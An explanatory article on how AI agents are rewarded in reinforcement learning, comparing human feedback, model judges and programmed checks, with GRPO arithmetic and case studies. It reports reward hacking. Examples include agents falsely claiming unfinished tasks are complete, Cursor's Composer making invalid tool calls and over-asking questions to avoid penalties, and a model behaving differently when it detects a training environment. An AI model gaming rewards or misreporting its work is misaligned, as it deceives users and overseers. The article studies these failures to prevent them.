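# Mixing human and AI feedback to reward AI agents for completing tasks

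## How an agent's attempt at a task becomes a reward

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as clicking, typing, running commands or calling other software. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but for an agent that changes bookings or repairs code, somebody has to decide what counts as success and how to check it. The score can come from a person who reads the attempt, a second language model that judges it, a program that tests the result, or a mixture of these. Mixtures attract interest because a training run needs tens of thousands of scores, more than people can give carefully, while automatic scores contain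 errors that training can amplify.

### From instruction to finished run

Suppose a customer has a return flight on Friday evening and asks an agent to move it to Sunday morning, keep the same cabin, and put any fare difference on the saved card. Researchers use many tasks like this. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of tests for agents that deal with customers, includes booking, changing and cancelling flights under an airline's rules. *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides working replicas of 153 real websites, with 448 tasks that involve a booking or another transaction. A wrong click on a replica doesn't affect any real booking, and software can restore the site to its starting state in about seven seconds.

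*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop such an agent follows. At each step the model receives a screenshot, the page's address and a short text on the effect of its last action. It writes out some reasoning, then calls one or more of 13 browser tools for actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and switching tabs. To change the flight, it would log in, open the reservation, search Sunday's departures, pick one, accept the fare difference and read the confirmation page. A tool called "done" ends the attempt and sends the customer a closing message. The complete record of actions, observations and stated reasoning is a run, which papers also call a trajectory or rollout. Runs for bookings tend to be fairly long. In *Agent Q* (2024), restaurant reservations on OpenTable took 13.9 steps on average.

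The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation based on everything in the run so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Eight attempts at the same task from the same starting state can therefore give eight different runs. One may choose a Sunday evening flight, another stop before the payment page, and another get everything right. Reinforcement learning needs this variation because it works by comparing better attempts with worse ones.

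### Who or what gives the score

An outcome reward is one score for the whole run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. A step reward scores a single action, so an agent might get credit for opening the right reservation and none for selecting a seat in the wrong cabin. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the outcome reward as the standard setting. Its weakness is that one number covers dozens of actions, most of which may have been fine.

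A human rater can read the entire run and judge it against what the customer meant, but this takes several minutes of a skilled person's time. The raters for *OSReward* (2026), a test of automatic scoring for computer-using agents, read every screenshot, thought and action. They also failed any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified through the site, even if it was correct.

A model judge sees only the parts of an agent's attempt that its designers include in the prompt, and each verdict costs about a cent. Yang and colleagues give their judge, GPT-4.1, the instruction, the closing message, three recent screenshots and a list of the actions with their effects. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545 in total. A person spending five minutes on each attempt would need 3,600 hours to judge them all.

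A programmed check inspects the final state of the site. Each run takes almost no time or money, but preparing the check takes a good deal of work. For the flight change, it would query the airline's database for one active return flight, on Sunday, before noon, in the original cabin, with the fare difference applied to the right card. Wang and colleagues' checks took about four seconds each, after human reviewers had spent two or three rounds of one to two hours on each site. Automation can shorten the preparation. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent clone sites and write the checks, which took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60 per site. In a small sample, human raters found only 76% of the checks correct.

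These sources can disagree about the same run because they look at different evidence. In the travel tasks of *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the first rail booking returns the word "submitted", and only the list of bookings shows whether a ticket exists. An agent that stops at "submitted" and reports success has produced a false success, a failed run that looks complete. Three screenshots may not reveal this, but a database query will. A database check can still miss a skipped confirmation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later version of the airline tests, requires the agent to list the details of a change and obtain an explicit yes before making it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses these airline tasks, counts a run as successful if the final database exactly matches that of a reference solution, so an agent that guessed right without asking would pass. The choice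 of source can also change the overall pass rate. A small agent on the test set of Wang and colleagues passed 30.0% of tasks by the programmed checks and 41.5% by a model judge.

Even a simple reward often has several parts. Yang and colleagues give −1 to a run that ends in repeated formatting errors and 0 to one that never reaches "done". Only a properly finished run goes to the judge, whose verdict becomes a 1 or a 0. The program that reads the verdict checks for "NOT SUCCESS" before "SUCCESS", because the longer phrase contains the shorter one.

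### From reward to updated model

Many current agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Older methods train a second model to estimate how well an attempt will score, and reward the agent for exceeding that estimate. GRPO replaces the estimate with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task.

1. The current policy attempts one task $G$ times from the same starting state. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question; Yang and colleagues, for whom every attempt ties up a live browser, used five runs.
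2. Each run $i$ receives a reward $R_i$ from whichever source the developers have chosen.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which tells how far the run lies above or below its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote during the run inherits the run's advantage, from the first click to the closing message.
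5. The training step raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The updated policy then attempts the next batch of tasks.

A limit on step 5 keeps one batch from changing the model too much. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the run took place. The training objective for that token is

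$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

Yang and colleagues chose values of 0.2 and 0.28, so training stops raising the probability of a token in a good run once it has risen by 28%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad run once it has fallen by 20%. They left out the original method's penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

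The same scheme can use step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* normalises each step's score against all the step scores in the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In its mathematics experiments, this worked better than a single score at the end. For the flight change, a mistake at the payment page would count against the actions that led up to it, but a good later step could still be rewarded.

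Dividing by the standard deviation has a large effect when rewards are 0 or 1. If the grader accepts one of eight runs, the mean is 0.125 and the sample standard deviation (which divides the sum of squared deviations by seven) is 0.354, so the accepted run has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.354, or about 2.47. If the grader accepts four, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.535, and each accepted run has an advantage of 0.94.

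| Accepted runs out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of an accepted run | Advantage of a rejected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.463 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.535 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.354 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the third column as $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the accepted share. Some descriptions, including the survey by Hu and colleagues, divide by eight instead of seven when computing the standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and 1.00 in place of 2.47 and 0.94. With either divisor, tasks that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed produce the largest advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the biases of the method.

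If all eight runs receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues discard such groups. Suppose that the flight change is hard and all eight runs fail, but the grader wrongly accepts the one that stopped at "submitted" with a cheerful closing message. A group that should have been discarded now trains the model towards that run, with an advantage of 2.47 on every token. The other seven runs get −0.35 each, including any that truthfully told the customer that the change had not gone through. On an easier task with four real successes, the same mistake would give the false success and the four real ones an advantage of 0.72 each. The false success therefore gets more than three times the advantage on the hard task, where no run succeeded.

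Wrong rejections do a different kind of damage. When the grader rejects the only successful run in a group, the group provides no training signal, so the model can't learn from that rare success. On an easy task where all eight runs succeed, if the grader wrongly rejects one, that run gets an advantage of −2.47.

### Measuring a grader's errors

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes. The invented counts below are for a model judge that scores 100 runs of a difficult task, 20 of which actually succeeded.

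| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Success recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Failure recall is the share of real failures that it rejects, here 72 of 80, also 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts, which equals one minus failure recall, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, here 18 of 26, or 69%.

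Precision depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the judge. If half of the runs succeed, the same judge reaches a precision of 90%. If only 2 in 100 succeed, precision falls to about 16%, and most of the runs it rewards are failures. With a false-positive rate of 10% and independent errors, the judge will accept at least one run in 57% of groups of eight failed runs. On hard tasks, therefore, a high proportion of the accepted runs are false successes, and each receives a large advantage.

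In practice, a judge's errors are seldom independent. If it accepts one run that stopped at "submitted", it will probably accept the next one too. This makes reward hacking possible, where an agent raises its reward without doing the task as intended. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. If a confident closing message earns a reward whether or not the booking went through, training makes such messages more frequent. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which is consistent with the arithmetic, but they worked with a small model on mathematics and not with agents.

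### Where human and AI feedback can meet

People and model judges need not take turns at scoring runs. Their contributions can meet at several points between the design of the reward and the use of the finished agent:

- In the labels that train a reward model, which is a model that learns to predict which runs are better. Yang and colleagues trained one on 12,500 runs that GPT-4.1 had labelled; people could supply some or all of such labels.
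- In the criteria that a judge applies. The human reviewers of Wang and colleagues wrote rubrics, or lists of criteria, for particular tasks, and models then scored runs against them.
- In the examples that calibrate a judge. A few dozen runs with human scores can go into its prompt as models of good judgement, or can help developers to set the score above which it accepts a run.
- In the audit of its verdicts. For *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, people scored runs that a model judge had also scored, and the two agreed on 88%. Lyu and colleagues recommend an audit before training starts, covering both what the judge wrongly accepts and how often the untrained policy produces it.
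- In signals from live users. A customer who reverses the change, complains or returns with the same request supplies evidence about a run that no rater may ever have read.

The human effort required differs greatly between these points. A rubric takes an hour or so to write and then applies to every run of its task, while a label covers only one run.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each source of feedback. Some want human judgment to remain the standard, because success ultimately means that the customer got what they wanted. Others rely on model judges, as *Weblica* does, because they consider many web tasks too open-ended for a program to check. Chae and colleagues prefer programmed checks wherever the site's state can be inspected, since the same result then always earns the same score. Hu and colleagues favour layered grading for ambiguous requests, with model judges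 scoring most runs and people auditing a subset. Sceptics expect an agent with enough training to find the flaws in any imperfect grader, so they would focus on limiting the damage. A model that has learned to exploit one grader may also behave worse in settings unrelated to the original task.

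## The case for rewards that come from people

The argument for human feedback is that only the person who requested a task can say directly whether the result suits them. A database query tests the conditions that its programmer thought of, and a model judge applies criteria that somebody else chose. For example, an airline customer might ask for a Sunday flight and get one with a nine-hour layover. The customer would reject it at a glance, but the query and the judge might both accept it because the request didn't mention layovers.

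The fullest version of this argument is in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, which trains coding agents. People leave much of what they want unsaid, and they often discover an expectation only when a result violates it. Every test, rubric or reward model is therefore a stand-in for what the user meant, and training widens the gap as the agent learns to exploit it. The team compares sources of reward on three qualities: how easily they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how well they resist exploitation as the agent improves. Unit tests scale well but cover only a small part of the intent. Model judges capture more of it but are easier to exploit. Expert review captures intent and resists exploitation, but it can't scale. The team calls users "the most faithful verifiers", because the intent is theirs and they judge a result by how useful it is to them.

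However, satisfaction doesn't always match success. A customer who reads that the agent has changed their flight will be satisfied until they reach the airport and find that it hasn't. The view is easier to defend if the standard is what the customer would say once they knew what the agent had done. Its practical value then depends on how much of the agent's work people see, and how soon they see it.

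### The early history

People supplied rewards for agents before language models could judge the agents' work. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing the agents the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the agent while the contractors kept comparing new clips.

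The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The totals for two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, determine the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimise the comparison loss over all the recorded choices:

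$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \Big(\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu(2)$ is the reverse, and both are 0.5 for a tie. Suppose the totals are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The loss is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they choose the second, in which case training changes the reward model more.

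With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The method also worked where nobody had a formula for the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The comparisons had to continue during training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

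*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used human feedback to train a version of GPT-3 to search the web through text commands and answer questions with quoted references. Contractors spent roughly 1,550 hours giving about 6,200 demonstrations of the browser in use, at 15 minutes each, and roughly 3,600 hours making 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, at 10 minutes each. Each comparison took about 150 times as long as one between clips, and two contractors agreed on only 73% of the comparisons.

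The model first imitated the demonstrations. A reward model trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons then picked the best of 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that the comparisons were essential, since imitation alone should not exceed 50%. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model improved the answers less than picking the best of 64 did.

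Automatic scoring has largely replaced both designs. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips, but developers of computer-using agents now score whole runs with programmed rules or, as in *SeekJudge* (2026), with a model judge. For browsing agents like WebGPT, model judges such as the GPT-4.1 judge of Yang and colleagues have replaced the human raters. Coding agents learn mostly from unit tests. Research on comparisons continues, however. *SP3O* (2026) drops the separate reward model and updates the policy from estimated differences between pairs of segments.

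### Cursor's training on live users

Human feedback has returned as a by-product of ordinary use. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, which runs on the company's own model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains this model on its users' reactions. They argue that a simulated coding environment can reproduce a computer quite well but not the person directing the agent. Simulated computers have flaws too. Federico Cassano said in a Sequoia Capital interview, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production.

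Each training cycle takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's data systems convert these responses into rewards.
3. The training procedure calculates how to change the model's weights, and applies the changes.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to catch serious regressions.
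5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and their reactions feed the next cycle.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor has not published its full reward formula, but a simpler system shows how a user's action can become a number. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an editor plugin suggests code and reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab. It reports a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The training procedure uses these reports directly, without a reward model, but a user who is interrupted before responding is recorded as having rejected the code.

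Live use also makes it hard to compare runs fairly. An agent can change a real customer's flight only once, so GRPO has no group of runs on the same request to compare. The reward therefore depends on how hard the request was and what mood the user was in, as well as on how well the agent did. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say that progress takes large batches.

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which serves different versions to different users. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are useful gains for a product with heavy traffic, but Cursor gave no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The edit and message measures also closely resemble the user reactions that training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent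 review would be.

### Two hacks, and whether users prevent them

Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, on tasks that it was likely to fail. A failed attempt at a hard task earned a negative reward, but Cursor discarded examples that contained invalid calls, so they earned no reward. Training can produce this behavior without rewarding invalid calls, because lowering the probability of every real attempt at a hard task raises the probability of all other outputs, including invalid calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

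The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a reply that asked a question and changed no code avoided any penalty for bad code. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never shifted back in favour of editing, however often Composer asked, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

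Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since there can be flaws anywhere from data collection to the final reward. But they claim that cheating is harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done will complain, whereas a simulated benchmark records a higher score when a cheat succeeds.

The two cases support only part of this claim. Both hacks exploited the rules that convert users' reactions into rewards. Users' annoyance could not correct those rules, so engineers had to, and in the case of the questions they were alerted by a fall in the editing rate. Users do make some hacks easier to detect, because useless replies lead to complaints and abandoned edits. They give much less protection against faults that they don't notice in time. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but code can work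 for an hour and still contain a security hole. Frequent releases also spread new hacks as quickly as corrections. Cursor published no comparison of hacking rates in live and simulated training, so the claim is plausible for failures that users notice but untested for those they don't.

### What users, raters and experts observe

Human feedback comes from people in very different positions. A user sees the result in their own work, a paid rater sees what the rating interface shows, and a domain expert can recognise faults that the other two would miss.

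| Source | What they observe | When the signal arrives | Likely biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, through their behaviour | The result in their own project or booking, but seldom every step behind it | From seconds for a suggestion to weeks for a hidden fault | More complaints than praise; silence can mean approval or an unnoticed error |
| Paid raters | Clips, answers or recorded runs, without the consequences | After minutes of reading, plus any wait for a rater | Persuasive presentation; guesses about what the user meant |
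| Domain experts | The same material, with the knowledge to find technical faults | Often later, because few people are qualified | Professional habits and standards that the user may not share |

Users' reactions are plentiful but mostly uninformative. *The Verification Horizon* draws on 125,528 records of senior software engineers using a coding assistant at work. A model judge used each reply to label the user's reaction to the preceding round of work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers who got what they wanted usually moved on to the next request. The judge had to cite the user's words as evidence and choose "neutral" when in doubt, so users were probably pleased or disappointed in some of the rounds labelled neutral.

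Even so, these reactions improved the model on tests that the engineers had no part in. The Qwen team trained one version to imitate the recorded work, and another to move towards the passages that users approved and away from those they rejected. The success rate rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which checks repairs to real software with unit tests, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. This is better evidence for the value of user feedback than Cursor's A/B test, because the measure of success is separate from the reactions used in training. However, the feedback came from expert users, and a model judge interpreted all of it. Cruder uses of the labels also did harm. Ignoring all the rejected passages, for example, reduced the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, apparently because much of the rejected work was still worth learning from.

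What users eventually do with an agent's work is better evidence of its quality than what they say about it, but it takes longer to observe. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied 151,837 segments of real use of a coding agent, each running from a user's request to the agent's signal that it had finished. They measured code survival, the fraction of the lines written in a segment that remained in the final merged change. Only 5,349 segments, under 4%, had a code survival label. About 6% had a label for whether the project accepted the overall change, a coarser measure because one change can contain work from several conversations and the user's own repairs. Explicit ratings can also be wrong, because users sometimes click by accident or discover bugs only after rating the work.

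Their results also support the view that programmed tests miss something. Models that learned to predict success only from benchmark runs did no better than chance on real outcomes, scoring 0.45 to 0.48, where 0.5 is random guessing. Whether an agent passes tests therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether people will keep its code. Noise in the real outcomes may explain some of this, since people delete good code for many reasons.

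Paid raters are available on demand and can judge runs before any customer is affected, but they can reward only what they are shown. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see torque. For *WebGPT*, contractors judged whether the references supported an answer, without doing their own research. This made their judgments more consistent, but it also rewarded the model for choosing references that raters would find convincing. A rater watching the recording of a flight change would have similar trouble knowing whether the customer minded the layover.

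Domain experts help most when spotting a fault takes training, such as a subtle error in a financial model. But they can't tell from their expertise alone what a particular user wanted. The engineers in the Qwen data were both users and experts, an advantage few consumer products can copy.

### What form the feedback should take

A person can do more than accept or reject a run. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six forms of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good certain kinds of state and action are, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained reward models on each form, then used those models to train agents in ten environments with simulated robots or driving.

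Other forms of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two descriptive forms usually did best. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, descriptions held up better than ratings or comparisons. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single form on one robot task, but on another it did no better than the average single form.

Software simulated all of this feedback using the true reward and expert agents, with random noise to represent human error. The experiment therefore shows how much a reward model can learn from each form of feedback when the answers are good, but not how long people take to answer or how often they are wrong. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because people gave them more consistently. For agents that book flights or write code, the simulations are a reason to record corrections when users offer them.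 A correction such as "The morning flight, not the evening one" identifies the mistake, which a low rating does not.

### The labour

Careful human scoring of long runs is expensive. The researchers behind *OSReward* spent roughly 800 hours to produce 1,019 labelled runs, including three independent readings of each run and a review of difficult cases:

$$\frac{800 \times 60}{1{,}019} \approx 47 \text{ minutes per run}$$

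A small training run might have 75 steps with 64 agent runs per step, or 4,800 agent runs. At 47 minutes each, scoring them by hand would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Ten raters would need 47 eight-hour days, and training would have to pause at every step until they finished.

These figures assume that people check runs as carefully as they would for a benchmark, but training can tolerate more errors. If one person reads each run once and nobody reviews the result, the time needed falls to at most a third, or about 1,250 hours for the small training run. At five minutes per run it would take 400 hours, though few people could properly check a hundred-step run that quickly.

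A reward model reduces the human time needed per reward because it can reuse each label. The comparisons for *WebGPT* took about as long as it would take people to score the small training run, but the reward model trained on them could then score any number of new answers. For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions. However, the agent then trains against a prediction of human judgment, which it can learn to exploit.

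Collecting feedback from live users avoids the cost of paid labelling but requires a very large volume of use. At the rate Wang, Chen and colleagues found for code survival, 4,800 labels would require about 136,000 segments of real work. Cursor has enough traffic to collect signals on that scale, but a team building its first booking agent would have to pay raters or find an automatic grader.

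## The case for model judges, and the case for programmed checks

A team without heavy traffic or a large budget for raters needs an automatic grader, which can be a model judge, a programmed check or a combination of the two. A judge can score tasks that nobody could write a test for. A check gives the same outcome the same score every time, no matter how convincingly the agent describes its work.

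### What judges can score

Programmed checks have trouble with tasks that have many right answers. The extreme case in *SeekJudge* is an instruction to draw a picture, where code can't list the acceptable results. Checks also read an application's internal data, so every application needs its own code, and a new version of the application can break that code. On a live website, the right answer may change too. If a task asks for the name of a company's chief executive, the stored answer becomes wrong when the company appoints a new one. A judge that sees the page the agent visited can accept the new name.

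Some checks compare actions instead of outcomes, which limits them further. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a method for training computer-using agents with step rewards, used one as a baseline. The code compares each of the agent's actions with the corresponding action in a successful run, testing whether the two are of the same type, whether a click lands inside the right element, and how closely any typed text matches. This works only where a reference action exists. If an agent finds the Sunday flight by a route that isn't in the recorded run, there is nothing to compare its actions with, so *PRO-CUA* scores steps with a model instead.

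Judges have also become cheap. SeekJudge runs on an open model with 9 billion parameters, at $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. A judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost about a hundred times as much on the same 43 runs. Delay is a bigger concern than price, because training has to wait for the verdicts. SeekJudge processes part of its input while the computer is still carrying out the agent's actions. This cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction, which lasts about 49 seconds.

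### What programmed checks can see

Screenshots often leave out the evidence that decides whether a task succeeded, such as the contents of a saved file or a setting in a closed menu. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built checks that read this hidden state for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Depending on the application, the code queries the browser's debugging interface, opens a database or reads the saved file. Each task has 6.9 checks on average, and the reward is the share that pass:

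$$R = \frac{N_{\text{pass}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

A run that passes six of seven checks gets a reward of 0.86. This partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which no run completes the task, if some runs pass more checks than others. It can also make an agent look more capable than it is. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% on these tasks but fully completed only 68.3% of them.

The stronger argument for checks is that training an agent against one, such as a database query, can't reward persuasive writing, because the agent's closing message has no effect on the query. Developers can also rerun a check on the same final state and read its code to see why a run failed. Wei and colleagues contrast this with judges, whose verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt and are hard to audit. An agent may still exploit a condition that the code doesn't test, so Hu and colleagues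 treat programmed rewards as approximations of a task, not as ground truth that can't be gamed.

The main work in using programmed checks is writing them, and model judges can help. Wei and colleagues had a coding agent write and test the checking code for each application. A strong agent then attempted about 15 easy or moderate tasks, and a language model judged each criterion from the recorded run and the final state. When its judgment differed from the check's result, the system looked for the cause and repaired the check if the code was at fault. The model's judgments improve the checks before training starts but do not supply the reward.

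### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judges, like Yang and colleagues' GPT-4.1 judge, read a text log and the last few screenshots once and return a verdict. They can miss anything that appeared only earlier in the run. Hu and colleagues' ZeroGUI shows a model the same screenshots several times and requires its answers to agree, which reduces false positives but adds no new evidence.

Showing the judge every screenshot creates a different problem. *SeekJudge* tested a judge on 123 runs that could each be decided from a single screenshot. The judge always received that screenshot, along with a varying number of others from the same run. As the number of images grew, the judge's F1 score fell from 68% to 61%. (F1 combines precision and success recall into one number, which is low if either is low.) Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, which means the extra screenshots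 made the judge more likely to accept failed runs. Adding the same number of noise images did not do the same harm, so the errors seem to come from the related content rather than the length of the input.

**Comparing the run with a known solution.** *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge a reference solution for each task. A language model explores an unfamiliar environment, invents tasks from what it finds, and trains an agent on them. Because the exploration comes first, the system can extract these solutions from it, with the key steps in order. It tries out each solution and discards the task if the solution fails.

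The judge, a large open model called Qwen3-235B-A22B, first checks the run for irrelevant, repeated or invented steps. A run that contains them without a clear reason scores zero. The judge then checks whether the run includes every essential step of the reference solution, or something equivalent. Correct runs score in a high band and incorrect runs in a low band, with the exact score depending on efficiency and mistakes along the way.

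Training against a plain judge barely improved the agent, even on good tasks. The scoring rules helped considerably, and the reference solutions brought the agent close to one trained on human-curated tasks. On average across two benchmarks, an agent with 14 billion parameters completed 29.8% of tasks before training, 52.3% after training on the invented tasks, and 57.4% after training on the human-curated ones. Since the two trained agents learned from different tasks, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The method also works on fewer tasks than a judge usually can, because it needs a known solution.

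**Searching the run for evidence.** *SeekJudge* splits the work among four agents, all of which are the same small model in different roles:

1. The Condense agent reads the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines.
2. The Ground agent works out what the action hit. The log may record only a click at position 128, 453, which this agent translates into the name of a button.
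3. The Seek agent reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the verdict, it picks one screenshot and writes a question about it.
4. The Analyze agent answers that question from that screenshot alone.

Seek and Analyze can repeat their exchange for up to eight rounds. For the flight change, Seek might pick the confirmation page and ask which departure date it shows. No agent reads more than two images at once, which avoids the interference that extra screenshots caused. The exchange helps mainly with finding where a run went wrong. In a test with larger models in these roles, removing it lowered F1 by 7.0 points for identifying faulty steps and by 2.3 points for judging whole runs.

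**Inspecting the computer after the run.** A judge cannot learn a fact from screenshots if none of them shows it. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge investigate the computer as the agent left it. The judge lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then opens menus and files to settle the unresolved ones. One example task requires notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, given instructions for judging but no training for it, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge asked the probe to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to prove failure.

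Wang, Lu and colleagues trained this judge with reinforcement learning, treating the verdicts of programmed checks as correct. Untrained judges, from a model with 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4, all agreed with the checks on 68% to 70% of runs, averaged over three benchmarks. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's agreement to 74%. On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the checks on 82% of runs with up to two rounds of probing and 74% with none. When it supplied the reward for an agent, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, or nine more tasks out of 280. The researchers compared this reward with rewards from other judges but not with rewards from the programmed checks.

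### SeekJudge's reward formula

SeekJudge rates each run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, such as how much of the goal the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model converts these ratings into one score for the run, $S_i$. The judge also puts every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score:

| Class of step | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes part of the task | +0.15 |
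| Makes a difficult choice correctly | +0.10 |
| Reverses an earlier mistake | +0.05 |
| Ordinary step on the right path | 0 |
| Detour from the right path | −0.05 |
| Continues past a visible warning | −0.05 |
| Repeats an action to no purpose | −0.05 |
| Wrong action that affects the result | −0.15 |
| Claims that an unfinished task is complete | −0.15 |

The reward for run $i$ adds the mean step score, multiplied by a weight of 2, to the score for the run:

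$$R_i = S_i + 2\,\bar{s}_i, \qquad \bar{s}_i = \frac{s_{i1} + s_{i2} + \dots + s_{iN}}{N}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is the score of step $k$, and $N$ is the number of steps in the run. Averaging the step scores keeps an agent from earning more just by taking more steps. Suppose a successful flight change has a run score of 0.90 and takes 12 steps, of which two complete part of the task and ten are ordinary. The step term is 2 × 0.30 / 12, or 0.05, so the reward is 0.95. A run that stops at "submitted" might have a run score of 0.40 and ten steps, the last of which makes a false claim. Its step term is −0.03, so its reward is 0.37.

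The step term always stays between -0.30 and 0.30, but GRPO can magnify small differences in reward. If all eight runs in a group fail and receive nearly the same run score, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies their remaining differences, including those in the step scores. With a judge like this, the agent can learn from a group that would provide no signal under a 0-or-1 check. Mistakes in the step labels also have their greatest effect in such groups.

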